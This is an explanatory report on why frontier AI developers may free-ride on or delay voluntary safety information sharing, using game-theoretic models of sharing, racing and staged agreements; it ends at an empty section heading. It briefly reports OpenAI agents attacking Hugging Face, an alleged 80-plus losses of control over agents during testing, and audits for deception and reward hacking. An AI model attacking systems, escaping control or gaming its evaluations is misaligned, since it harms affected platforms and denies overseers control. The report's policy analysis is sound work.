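# Free-riding and delay in voluntary safety information sharing among AI developers

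## What developers are asked to share, and what free-riding and delay mean

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2023 they have promised, in several rounds, to report accidents, allow outside audits and tell one another about dangers they find in their models. Most of these promises are voluntary, and a company that fulfills one late usually faces no penalty.

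What one company learns about safety is often just as useful to its rivals, so a company can benefit from the others' disclosures and spending while contributing little or nothing itself. Economists call this free-riding, and it is a known weakness of voluntary sharing arrangements. Delay means that a developer puts off a commitment it expects to accept, or puts off carrying out one it has already accepted. The two overlap when a developer keeps receiving the others' findings while it waits. A company that is late because its engineers are still working out what went wrong is not free-riding.

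### The three commitments

Incident reporting means formally notifying someone, normally an authority, that a system caused harm or nearly did. A developer may also publish the notice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software. OpenAI later began to voluntarily disclose other incidents to the public, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

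Audit access is permission for outsiders to inspect what the public cannot see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. It grades audits into four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. For example, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (13 November 2026) says that staff of Transluce, an outside assessor, will work on site at OpenAI for six weeks and review the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure that scores a model). Three days later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR as additional assessors. OpenAI says they see what "each evaluation needs" (quoted in ITPro's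 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), so two auditors of the same company may have quite different access.

Safety-information sharing is the exchange of vulnerabilities, threats, dangerous capabilities and safety methods among developers, or between developers and government. Six companies (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, under a March 2025 agreement. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats of theft or tampering, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, a company that discovers a jailbreak, a form of words that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, could pass it to the other five so that they can test their own models.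 Recipients may use the information only for safety and security.

The brief's main purpose is to distinguish sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people confuse with it. Sharing is continuous and runs in several directions among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting begins with a defined event and runs one way, normally from company to authority, within a set period. Incident response means containing the damage while it is happening. It falls mainly to the developer's own technical, legal and security teams, with the affected parties and sometimes outside contractors. The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop in May 2026 that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

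The Frontier Model Forum argues that members will share less if joining a sharing group exposes them to reporting duties, so near-misses below the threshold for a formal report should go through the voluntary channel. It also warns that companies will file unreliable reports if they must explain an incident's causes before they have had time to finish analyzing them. This advice is reasonable, but it comes from the companies' own body, and longer deadlines would also suit a company that wanted more time for other reasons. A short first notice followed by a full analysis would address the Forum's concern and still leave a date for checking whether a company reported on time.

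### Published findings and members-only findings

Whether others can free-ride on a finding depends on who can access it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues use two tests from economics. A good is non-rivalrous if one person's use leaves no less for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it. A public good, such as a stable climate, is non-rivalrous and non-excludable. A club good is non-rivalrous but excludable; the paper's examples include satellite networks and academic journals.

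Any number of developers can use a safety finding, such as knowledge of a jailbreak, without leaving less for others. Whether others can be excluded from it depends on how the developer shares it. If the developer publishes the finding, it is a public good, and a rival that has never disclosed anything can read it immediately. If the developer tells only the members of a group, the finding is a club good, and the group can shut out those who do not contribute. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reciprocity rule under which only developers that contribute information receive any. They would receive information about risks, harms and safeguards, while details of how a model was built would go only to government.

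Limiting shared information to members of a club has drawbacks. The developer that most needs a warning may be outside the club, and an accident there can hurt members too. The club also has to measure contributions somehow, or members can free-ride by receiving information without sharing any. Some arrangements try to restrict access to sensitive information while still informing outsiders. An alliance led by the chip maker Nvidia has proposed an exchange that would collect security incidents in confidence and then publish recommendations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amazon Becomes The Newest Member Of Nvidia-Led Open Secure AI*.

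Free-riding does not always stop people from supplying a public good. Blomquist and colleagues cite the economist Mancur Olson's "privileged group", whose members gain enough from a good to supply it whatever others do. They apply the idea to states, but a developer with a great deal to lose from an accident could be in the same position. Forum members may also share readily where their commercial interests coincide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information through the Forum about Chinese firms that copy their models by training on the outputs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. All three lose money to the same outsiders, so this cooperation is weak evidence that a developer would share a finding that embarrasses it.

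### Four ways of holding back

A developer can stay out of a sharing arrangement entirely. A membership list shows who is absent, but not why. SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House's nonbinding accord on AI in autumn 2026, yet neither was among the Forum's six sharing members that May. The Forum had started with its own members and spoke of extending the arrangement to other frontier companies, so an outside company's absence doesn't prove that it refused to join.

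A developer can join late, avoiding the early work and expense while benefiting from what the first members built. Joining late isn't necessarily free-riding, however. Amazon joined Nvidia's alliance after its membership had grown from 40 to more than 120, but contributed two software tools.

A developer can join a sharing arrangement and still share little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' published safety policies, gave one company only 50 per cent for sharing with peers and governments because the company hedged its commitments with "may" and "aim to". Developers can also give auditors less access than they promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the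 pilot appeared much more restrictive.

A developer can also keep a promise late, but outsiders can establish this only if the promise had a date. Signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), so from 1 January 2027 anyone can ask for the auditor's name. The French presidency gave no timetable and no sanctions when it announced a joint text on incident reporting and independent assessment in November, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes. A fine for lateness would not fix such a text, because nobody can be late when no deadline has been set.

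### What disclosure costs and what it brings

The obvious risk of sharing is to reputation, because a company that reports an accident looks worse, at least for a while, than one that had the same accident and kept quiet. Telling only the regulator limits the public damage, but the regulator may still conclude that the company's practices are inadequate, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out. The same paper raises the possibility that a developer under pressure to publish may stop examining itself closely, so as to have nothing unfavourable to disclose. That would be worse than delay, which at least leaves a finding that could come out later.

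The legal risk of disclosure became concrete on 16 November 2026, when California sued OpenAI. According to NPR, the state drew partly on the company's own disclosures and alleged that OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had made public. The case could lead other developers to disclose less, though silence also carried legal risk, because the state accused OpenAI of misleading the public and stonewalling the investigation. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, rules that shield a company from liability for what it reports, because without them companies may have strong reasons to suppress information. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even an unfounded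 fear of an antitrust case may deter rivals from working together on safety.

Sharing can also help rivals. An incident log can reveal what an unreleased model can do, and Kolt and colleagues concede that a good alignment technique (a method of making a model behave as intended) is a capability as well as a safeguard. The size of this disadvantage depends on what other developers do. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), if all N developers publish their capability findings at once, each advance moves them all forward equally, and each wins the race with probability 1/N. A developer that published alone would have no such protection. The paper treats publishing safety findings as a separate policy with different effects, which is one reason to keep the two kinds of finding apart where possible. Sharing also takes staff time, because someone has to collect,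 write up and check the information.

In return, a developer gets the others' findings, which can help it avoid repeating their failures or duplicating their work. The Forum reports concrete improvements at member firms from its first year. A developer that shares also earns trust. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) observes that a company that is open about its intentions and actions can make others more confident that it will cooperate, and so more willing to cooperate themselves. The largest benefit may be preventing an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), referring to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, says one developer's carelessness "could devastate the entire industry". But every developer gets this benefit, including those that disclose nothing, while only those that share bear the burden of disclosure.

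### Two games

Suppose two developers, A and B, each hold one safety finding. Using illustrative numbers, each finding is worth 3 to the other company, and disclosing it reduces the owner's payoff by 2 because of legal work, embarrassment and staff time. If disclosure means publication, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B shares | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
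| **A shares** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **A holds back** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

A is better off by 2 if it holds back, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both hold back and get 0, when each would have got 1 if both had shared.

Now let the companies use a club with the reciprocity rule, so that a developer that contributes nothing receives nothing.

| Assurance game | B shares | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
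| **A shares** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **A holds back** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Here A does best to share if B shares, and to hold back if B holds back. Everything turns on what A expects. Askell and colleagues give the general condition: with p as the probability that the other side cooperates, cooperation is rational when

p × (both share) + (1 − p) × (I share alone) > p × (I alone hold back) + (1 − p) × (both hold back).

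In the assurance game, A shares if 3p − 2 > 0, which means it must think B is more than two-thirds likely to share. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would share only if 3p − 2 > 3p, which no value of p satisfies.

The remedies therefore differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't help, and neither does a safe harbour on its own. If a safe harbour cuts the cost of disclosure from 2 to 0.5, holding back is still better by 0.5. A remedy has to make holding back worse for a developer than disclosing. A fine would do this, as would the kind of bond that Kolt and colleagues suggest, which developers pay in advance and get back gradually as they take part in good faith. In the assurance game, the same cut in cost lowers the confidence A needs from two-thirds to one-sixth. Seeing others do their part also helps, as does a minimum-participation clause, under which an agreement binds nobody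 until enough parties have joined. Askell and colleagues note that every change to the payoffs or probabilities that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves an assurance game (which they call the Stag Hunt), but the reverse does not hold.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practice as a Stag Hunt, but this is a modelling choice, not an observation of companies. Developers may have less common interest in care than either game assumes. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two careless players earn 2 each per round and two careful players earn 1 each, so in a single round they have no common interest in care. They have one only when the maximum private risk that careless play builds up exceeds about 13 per cent. Developers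 who privately think a disaster is less likely than that might sign a pledge and see nothing to gain from keeping it.

The tables also leave out repeated dealings and partial cooperation. Companies deal with one another repeatedly, and the prospect of retaliation can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble an assurance game. Cooperation also comes in degrees, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge about their own framework. A table with two rows cannot represent a developer that shares half of what it knows, or shares it three months later than promised.

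Evidence on whether a developer gains by free-riding or delaying comes from five sources. Formal models that include timing derive the conditions under which waiting is beneficial, but their results hold only for the payoffs they assume. Experiments show how people and language models behave when they face similar payoffs, usually with small stakes. The AI developers' own record, which runs to December 2026, covers the companies in question but offers few cases, and much of it depends on what those companies chose to disclose. Chemical, electricity and nuclear firms have run voluntary schemes for far longer, but under different regulators and with technology that changes more slowly. Agreements between states provide the most experience with duties that increase in stages, but it is unclear how much of that experience applies to firms.

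## Formal models of when waiting pays

### Joining now or one period later

Suppose a developer can join a sharing group now or one period later. If it joins now, it receives the members' information, which is worth v to it. Some of that information would have reached it anyway, through published papers, public fixes or staff who change jobs. If outsiders get a share q for nothing, joining adds only (1 − q)v. The developer also has to disclose its own findings, at a cost of c. In return its risk of an accident falls by Δp, because other members can check the findings and suggest repairs. An accident would cost it L. It does better to join now if

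(1 − q)v + Δp × L > c.

This condition is an illustration, not a published result, and the numbers here are only examples. Let v = 10, Δp = 0.01, L = 500 and c = 8. If outsiders get 80 per cent of the members' information, the left side is 2 + 5 = 7, which is less than 8, so the developer waits. If they get 20 per cent, the left side is 8 + 5 = 13, and the developer joins. The decision changes at q = 0.7. Publishing findings therefore protects more people but also gives outsiders less reason to join.

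L includes only the developer's own loss. Suppose an accident at this developer would cost each of six developers 500, for example because governments would restrict the whole industry. Cutting the risk by 0.01 is worth 30 to the six together, but only 5 to the developer that discloses. At q = 0.8 it still waits, although the group would gain much more than the 8 that disclosure costs.

The condition also assumes that the developer avoids the cost c by waiting. This holds for writing up one period's findings, if nobody asks for them later, but not for a one-off cost such as building a reporting system, which the developer must pay whenever it joins. If it values money next period at 90 per cent of money now, putting off a payment of 8 saves only 0.8, and it should join immediately even at q = 0.8. It would wait only if it expected the cost to fall below about 1.1 by the next period. A new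 safe harbour could lower the cost that far, so a government that announces legal protection a year before it takes effect may encourage developers to delay sharing until then.

### Rivals that share security information

Economists worked on a similar problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to pool what they knew about attacks on their computers. Several industries set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) to do this. Membership was voluntary. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) asked whether members would have any reason to share.

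In their model, two firms each choose how much to spend on security. Firm 1 spends x₁ and shares a fraction θ₁ of what that spending teaches it, between nothing and everything. Its chance of a breach, P₁, falls as its own spending rises and as the other firm's shared spending, θ₂x₂, rises. Each extra dollar helps less than the one before. A breach costs the firm L₁, so it minimizes

P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁.

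Gordon and colleagues assume that a breach at one firm does not affect the other's profits. They wanted to know whether firms would still have reasons to keep quiet without the obvious one, which is gaining customers from a rival's breach.

Suppose first that someone can enforce sharing. In the simplest version of the paper's model, a dollar of shared spending replaces a dollar of the recipient's own. If two firms would each spend 10 alone, and each must share half of what it learns, each now spends 6.67 and receives the equivalent of 3.33, so it is exactly as secure as before for a third less money. In more general versions, security can rise or fall. In one of the paper's examples, a firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. A firm's total expected cost, counting both spending and breaches, always falls. Sharing can therefore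 save money without making anyone safer, which would matter if AI developers treated their rivals' warnings as a reason to do less testing of their own.

When each firm can choose how much to share, it does better by sharing less, even though disclosure has no direct cost in this model. The model leaves out legal expenses, embarrassment and any help to a competitor's sales. When firm 1 discloses more, firm 2 relies on what it receives and spends less itself. Firm 2 then has less to pass on, and firm 1's costs rise. (The formal proposition gives the wrong sign for this effect, but costs rise in both the text and the steps of the proof.) Gordon and colleagues conclude that, without added incentives, the only equilibrium is no sharing. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no firm can gain by changing its own choice alone. A firm whose partner shares nothing neither gains nor loses by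 sharing, because it has no incoming information to lose, but even a tiny cost of disclosure would make sharing nothing the better choice.

Their remedy is for the sharing body to charge each member for the losses that other members suffer from breaches, and to pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the expected value of those losses under full sharing and ideal spending. A firm that withheld a useful warning would then expect to pay for the consequences. If every member shared fully and spent the ideal amount, charges and subsidies would cancel out on average. The body would need to verify each member's losses and know how spending affects the risk of a breach. For frontier AI, where the worst accidents have not happened, nobody could calculate the subsidy with much confidence.

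Gordon and colleagues had little evidence, but it was consistent with free-riding. In a 2002 survey, about 48 per cent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said it notified an ISAC. But companies' embarrassment, or their not having heard of ISACs, could also explain these answers.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Two firms with competing products first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. A firm's disclosures may leak and scare away its own customers, and they also make its rival's customers more confident, because those customers know the rival is learning from the firm's experience.

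Disclosure immediately benefits the rival, and the disclosing firm gains through prices. A rival with stronger demand raises its price, which lets the disclosing firm raise its own without losing as many customers. Up to a point, this gain exceeds the damage from leaks. Gal-Or and Ghose find that sharing and investment are then strategic complements, meaning that when one firm does more of either, the other's best response is to do more of both. Firms share more when their products are closer substitutes, since they have more to gain from softer price competition. Larger firms also share more.

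Gal-Or and Ghose then let one firm commit before the other decides. The first firm shares more than it would if both chose at the same time, because it knows the second will respond by sharing more too, and both make higher profits. The late joiner in this version isn't a free-rider. Some of the extra profit comes from customers, however. Gal-Or and Ghose describe the mechanism as tacit collusion, and they want legislation that lets sharing bodies coordinate on security but stops their members from colluding on prices.

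The two papers disagree because the recipient uses the information differently in each. In Gordon and colleagues' model, it spends less on its own security, which leaves less for the disclosing firm to benefit from, whereas in Gal-Or and Ghose's it sells more and charges more, which helps the disclosing firm. In the second model, however, neither firm shares anything if sharing reduces customers' confidence. Free-riding can also return if the cost of security grows with sales and shared information lets the rival cut its price by lowering its cost per sale.

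AI developers could be in either position. A bank that buys access to a model may well prefer a supplier that learns from its competitors' accidents. But most individual users will never hear about a confidential exchange, and a published accident could make them trust every developer less. Some safeguards, such as a filter that screens every query, also cost more as use grows, so a developer that shared a cheaper filter could help its competitors lower their prices.

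### Racing and pacing under a shared risk

The firms in the security models make each decision once, whereas AI developers decide repeatedly and can respond to what the others have done. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this continuing rivalry in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They wrote in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. The temptation not to slow down is similar to the temptation to withhold a safety finding, because restraint by the leading firm protects both firms while the leader bears the cost.

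Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g. A firm at full speed always gains on the threshold because g is less than 1. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard, or probability of disaster per unit of time, is positive and stays the same or increases as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

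Until then, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profit at a rate of e^(αA₁ − βA₂). Its profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β. Because α is greater than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. A firm that follows the pacing strategy acts according to its position:

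- If the firms are level and exactly at the threshold, both advance at speed g and never face any risk.
- If they are level and slightly above it, both pause until safety catches up.
- If they are level but far above it, both race, because waiting would take too long.
- If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader stops at whatever distance above the threshold suits it best and waits for the other, or races forever if stopping doesn't pay.

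The calculation is simplest when the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. Suppose the firms start level and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) without risk, so each unit of current profit is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but the firms can lose everything at rate λ, so each unit is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

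λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the right side is 0.10. If a period is a year, both firms do at least as well by pacing together once the hazard above the threshold reaches about 10 per cent a year.

This inequality compares two joint outcomes. It is not the full condition for an equilibrium, because each firm controls only its own speed and might gain by deviating from either outcome. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem accounts for such deviations. With a constant hazard, the theorem's two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, or 0.10 and 0.25 in the example. The table adds a discount rate of r = 0.5.

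| Hazard above the threshold | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Strategies that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.50 | 2.86 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.50 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 2.50 | 2.00 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.50 | 1.67 | Pacing only |

When the hazard is below 0.10, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing from the threshold. Each firm earns more when both race than when both pace, and a firm that switches to racing forever earns at least that much whatever its rival does.

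Between 0.10 and 0.25, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race. This is the assurance game again, played over time. A firm can't bring about the better outcome just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the hazard rises with the gap, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival draws level. If the rival then paces as well, both are permanently safe. If the rival always races, slowing down gives the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing at once. A leader that expects its rival to keep racing will therefore race too, although slowing down would reduce its payoff by only 1.5 per cent.

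Above 0.25, the racing strategy is no longer an equilibrium. This cutoff is higher than the first because it contains α instead of α − β. When both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but also suffers less from its rival's. A firm that slows down alone loses the growth but suffers just as much from its rival's, so it needs a larger reduction in risk to make slowing down worthwhile. It also needs a lead, since a firm that is level with its rival cannot hold the frontier back while the rival races on. Even at a high hazard, the firms may not be cautious from the start, because the pacing strategy itself has the leader race if safety begins far enough behind.

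Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that respond to each other's past behaviour. Suppose both agree to pace, and to race forever if either breaks the agreement. If the hazard is at or below the second cutoff, this threat can sustain pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing. We can therefore tell whether pacing is possible by comparing the two payoffs, but not whether the firms will settle on it.

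Faster progress on safety helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.10. At a hazard of 0.15, pacing is then the only equilibrium, whereas both racing and pacing were equilibria before. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the gap, racing remains an equilibrium for some levels of risk even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

Sharing safety findings should speed up safety research and so raise g, but Fudenberg and Koh treat g as given. In their model, neither firm pays for safety research or can withhold its results, so their conclusions about pacing do not directly apply to free-riding on safety findings.

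### Hidden capabilities

So far, each firm has seen the other's capabilities at every moment, but real developers have AI models that the public has not seen. Fudenberg and Koh extend their analysis to the case where a new AI model becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and create risk, only when the firm deploys it after a fixed lag. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race unseen for the length of the lag. I call this length T in the formula below to distinguish it from the loss L.

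A developer that starts racing first builds a lead of (1 − g)T before its rival notices and starts racing too, and the rival can never close this lead.

If the hazard is below the first cutoff, the firms cannot sustain pacing with any lag. Between the two cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough, and above the second they can do so however long the lag is. With the example's numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of zero at a hazard of 0.10, about 0.96 periods at 0.15 and 2.5 periods at 0.20. If a period is a year, firms that face a hazard of 0.15 could keep their models hidden for about eleven and a half months before the agreement broke down. These lengths would change with the example's assumptions, including the discount rate. In general, the less dangerous the technology is, the sooner each firm must be able to see what the other is doing.

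Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking a developer's internal research. This works only if the rival learns what the evaluator finds, so private reports to the developer don't shorten the lag. Splitting an exchange into small steps addresses the same problem by limiting how much one side can gain before the other responds.

### When knowing more raises the danger

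Openness about capabilities can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so adding safety reduces a team's progress by the same amount. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

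Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In one, no team knows any capability, including its own. In another, each team knows only its own. In the last, every team knows every capability. For two teams and μ = 1.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
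| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Ignorance of capabilities is safest in both rows. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to stay in the race, and when all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety if the second team is close behind. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, the leader needs a lead of 1 before it adopts full safety. With an enmity of 0.5, it needs a lead of only 0.5, and making capabilities public is then slightly less dangerous than keeping them private.

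This result is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's because information has a different use in each model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, and then the race is over. A team that discovers a strong rival cannot bargain with it or punish it later, so it can only respond by taking more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other continuously and can reward restraint or respond to a breach. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to help if developers have already agreed on a limit that the information would let them check. Otherwise, they may mainly learn how close the race is.

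Neither paper deals with safety information, meaning information about how models fail and which safeguards work. Capability information concerns how powerful a model is and how quickly it is improving. In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a good safety finding would let a team achieve the same protection while giving up less progress, which should reduce the danger. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that sharing discoveries could build trust and lower enmity, but acknowledge that secrecy can hinder this.

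One incident log can contain both kinds of information. Kolt and colleagues propose separating them. This is easier for a jailbreak, which a developer can describe without revealing much about the model, than for an accident that happened because the model was unusually capable.

### Pledges backed by penalties

A developer that gains by joining a sharing group may also gain by withholding its findings once it is a member. The developer in the first illustration has v = 10, Δp × L = 5 and c = 8. As a member, it receives the full 10 even if it withholds, unless the group notices. Withholding saves it 8 but adds 5 in accident risk, so it gains 3.

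Suppose the group punishes withholding by excluding the developer for one period, so that the developer loses (1 − q)v. If 20 per cent of the information reaches outsiders, an excluded developer loses 8, and exclusion deters withholding if the group detects more than three cases in eight. If 80 per cent reaches outsiders, the developer loses only 2, and exclusion does not deter withholding even if the group detects every case.

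A separate penalty for breaking the pledge could work in both situations. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) model such penalties in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development*. Developers in a race can act independently or enter a binding agreement to act safely, and either their peers or a public authority punishes those that break it. Han and colleagues compare this with punishing all risky conduct, even by developers that promised nothing. They find that blanket punishment can produce socially harmful results, while voluntary agreements with penalties produce beneficial ones across the short races they study.

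Most promises by AI developers lack the penalty on which this result depends. The penalty also applies only to developers that have signed a pledge. It can make a signatory keep its promise on time if the pledge sets a date, but it does not directly affect a developer that refuses to sign, and it could give a hesitant one a reason to delay signing. The choice of date also matters. In the research on software flaws that *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes, the best disclosure deadline gives the vendor enough time to repair a flaw but not so much that it can neglect it.

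Binding rules can also create free-riding if they cover only some of the parties. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. If a regulator sets a weak minimum standard for the specialist alone, the final product can be less safe than it would be with no rule. The developer knows that the specialist must meet the minimum, so it spends less on safety and leaves the specialist to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both firms avoid this and can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

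Laufer and colleagues study a supply chain, not a group of rivals, but a pledge signed by only the most careful developers could have a similar weakness if the other developers treated it as a reason to do less.

### Assumptions that decide the answer

The estimated benefit of coordination depends heavily on how dangerous the modeller assumes AI to be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three developers who either race or follow a common rule. If racing has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the rule reduces that chance by 69 percentage points; if the chance is 25 per cent, the reduction is 21 points. Both starting figures come from forecasting groups, and the paper notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of only 5 to 10 per cent. In the more dangerous case, a racing developer accepts a month's delay only if this cuts the hazard by 8.3 per cent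 a month. In the less dangerous case, a cut of 1.7 per cent a month is enough.

The models also simplify who is competing. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that care only about their own profits. They point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. More firms could make pacing harder to sustain. Risk in their model depends only on the most capable firm, so with six firms, one that stayed out of an agreement could undo the restraint of the other five.

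A model with more than one equilibrium does not determine which one the developers will reach, because that depends on what they expect of one another, and perhaps on public statements or habit. Real decision-makers also do not always work out their best response, so experiments such as the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* are a useful check on these models.

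The largest gap is that none of these models includes a developer that discovers a flaw and decides when to report it. Firms in the security models choose how much to share but not when, and Fudenberg and Koh's deployment lag is fixed in advance. The illustration with q and v includes a choice of date, but only between two periods and with made-up values.

Researchers could estimate some of those values. If members of the Frontier Model Forum recorded when they circulated each warning, and non-members recorded when they fixed the same flaw, the time between the two would roughly show how much information leaks out and how quickly. The cost of disclosure would be harder to estimate, because it includes lawsuits that a developer who stays silent may never face.

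## Theory of agreements that proceed in stages

A staged agreement divides a large commitment into steps, and each party takes the next step only if the others have taken the last one. Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1950s, mostly with arms control, trade, charity and climate treaties in mind. Their models show why small steps can succeed where one large exchange fails, but some also predict that the steps will be slow or stop too early.

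### One large exchange or many small ones

Suppose two developers each have a file of safety findings. Sharing a file lowers its owner's payoff by 6 and raises the recipient's by 10. If both share, each gains 4. But this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer is better off by 6 if it keeps its own file, whatever the other does, so neither shares.

Now let them split the files into small parts. Each part costs 1 to give and brings the recipient 1.67, which is the same ratio as before. After each round there is a chance w of another round, and the series ends as soon as either developer withholds a part. A developer that always gives gains 0.67 per round, or 0.67/(1 − w) on average over the whole series. A developer that withholds gets 1.67 once and nothing afterwards. Giving is therefore worthwhile if

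0.67 / (1 − w) ≥ 1.67,

which is true when w is at least 0.6.

The size of the parts doesn't affect this threshold. If the developers could repeat the full exchange, they would also need a 0.6 chance of another round. Splitting the file helps because each developer has only one, and a single exchange has no next round to lose. It also limits a developer's loss to 1, instead of 6, if its partner stops giving. If w is five-sixths, the series lasts six rounds on average, so each developer can still expect to gain 4, as in the full exchange.

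This reasoning fails if both developers know which round is the last. Suppose there are six rounds. In the sixth, a developer saves 1 by withholding and has no future cooperation to lose, so both withhold. Each therefore knows that the other will withhold in the sixth round regardless of what happens in the fifth, so both also withhold in the fifth. The same argument applies to each earlier round, so the developers never exchange anything.

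In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling described how splitting a promise into parts makes it easier to keep. Suppose two people each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does the same. Whoever pays first may find that the other doesn't pay, but if they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time. Schelling also recommended that parties with a large issue to settle negotiate minor ones first for practice, so that each can see that the other values good faith. Either party could still withhold the last instalment, so his advice works best when they expect to need each other's trust afterwards, as companies in the same industry usually do.

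Marx and Matthews (2000) identified another way to get people to contribute in the last round. According to the summary by Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007), who tested the result in the laboratory, giving over several rounds can achieve more than giving in a single round, but only if completing the project brings a sudden extra benefit. Suppose the six parts of each file make up a joint set of tests, and the complete set is worth an extra 2 to each developer. Withholding the last part now saves a developer 1 but loses it 2, so each developer gives its last part if it expects the other to do the same. If both expect to give in the last round, they have a reason to give in the earlier rounds too.

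### Disclosures that nobody can take back

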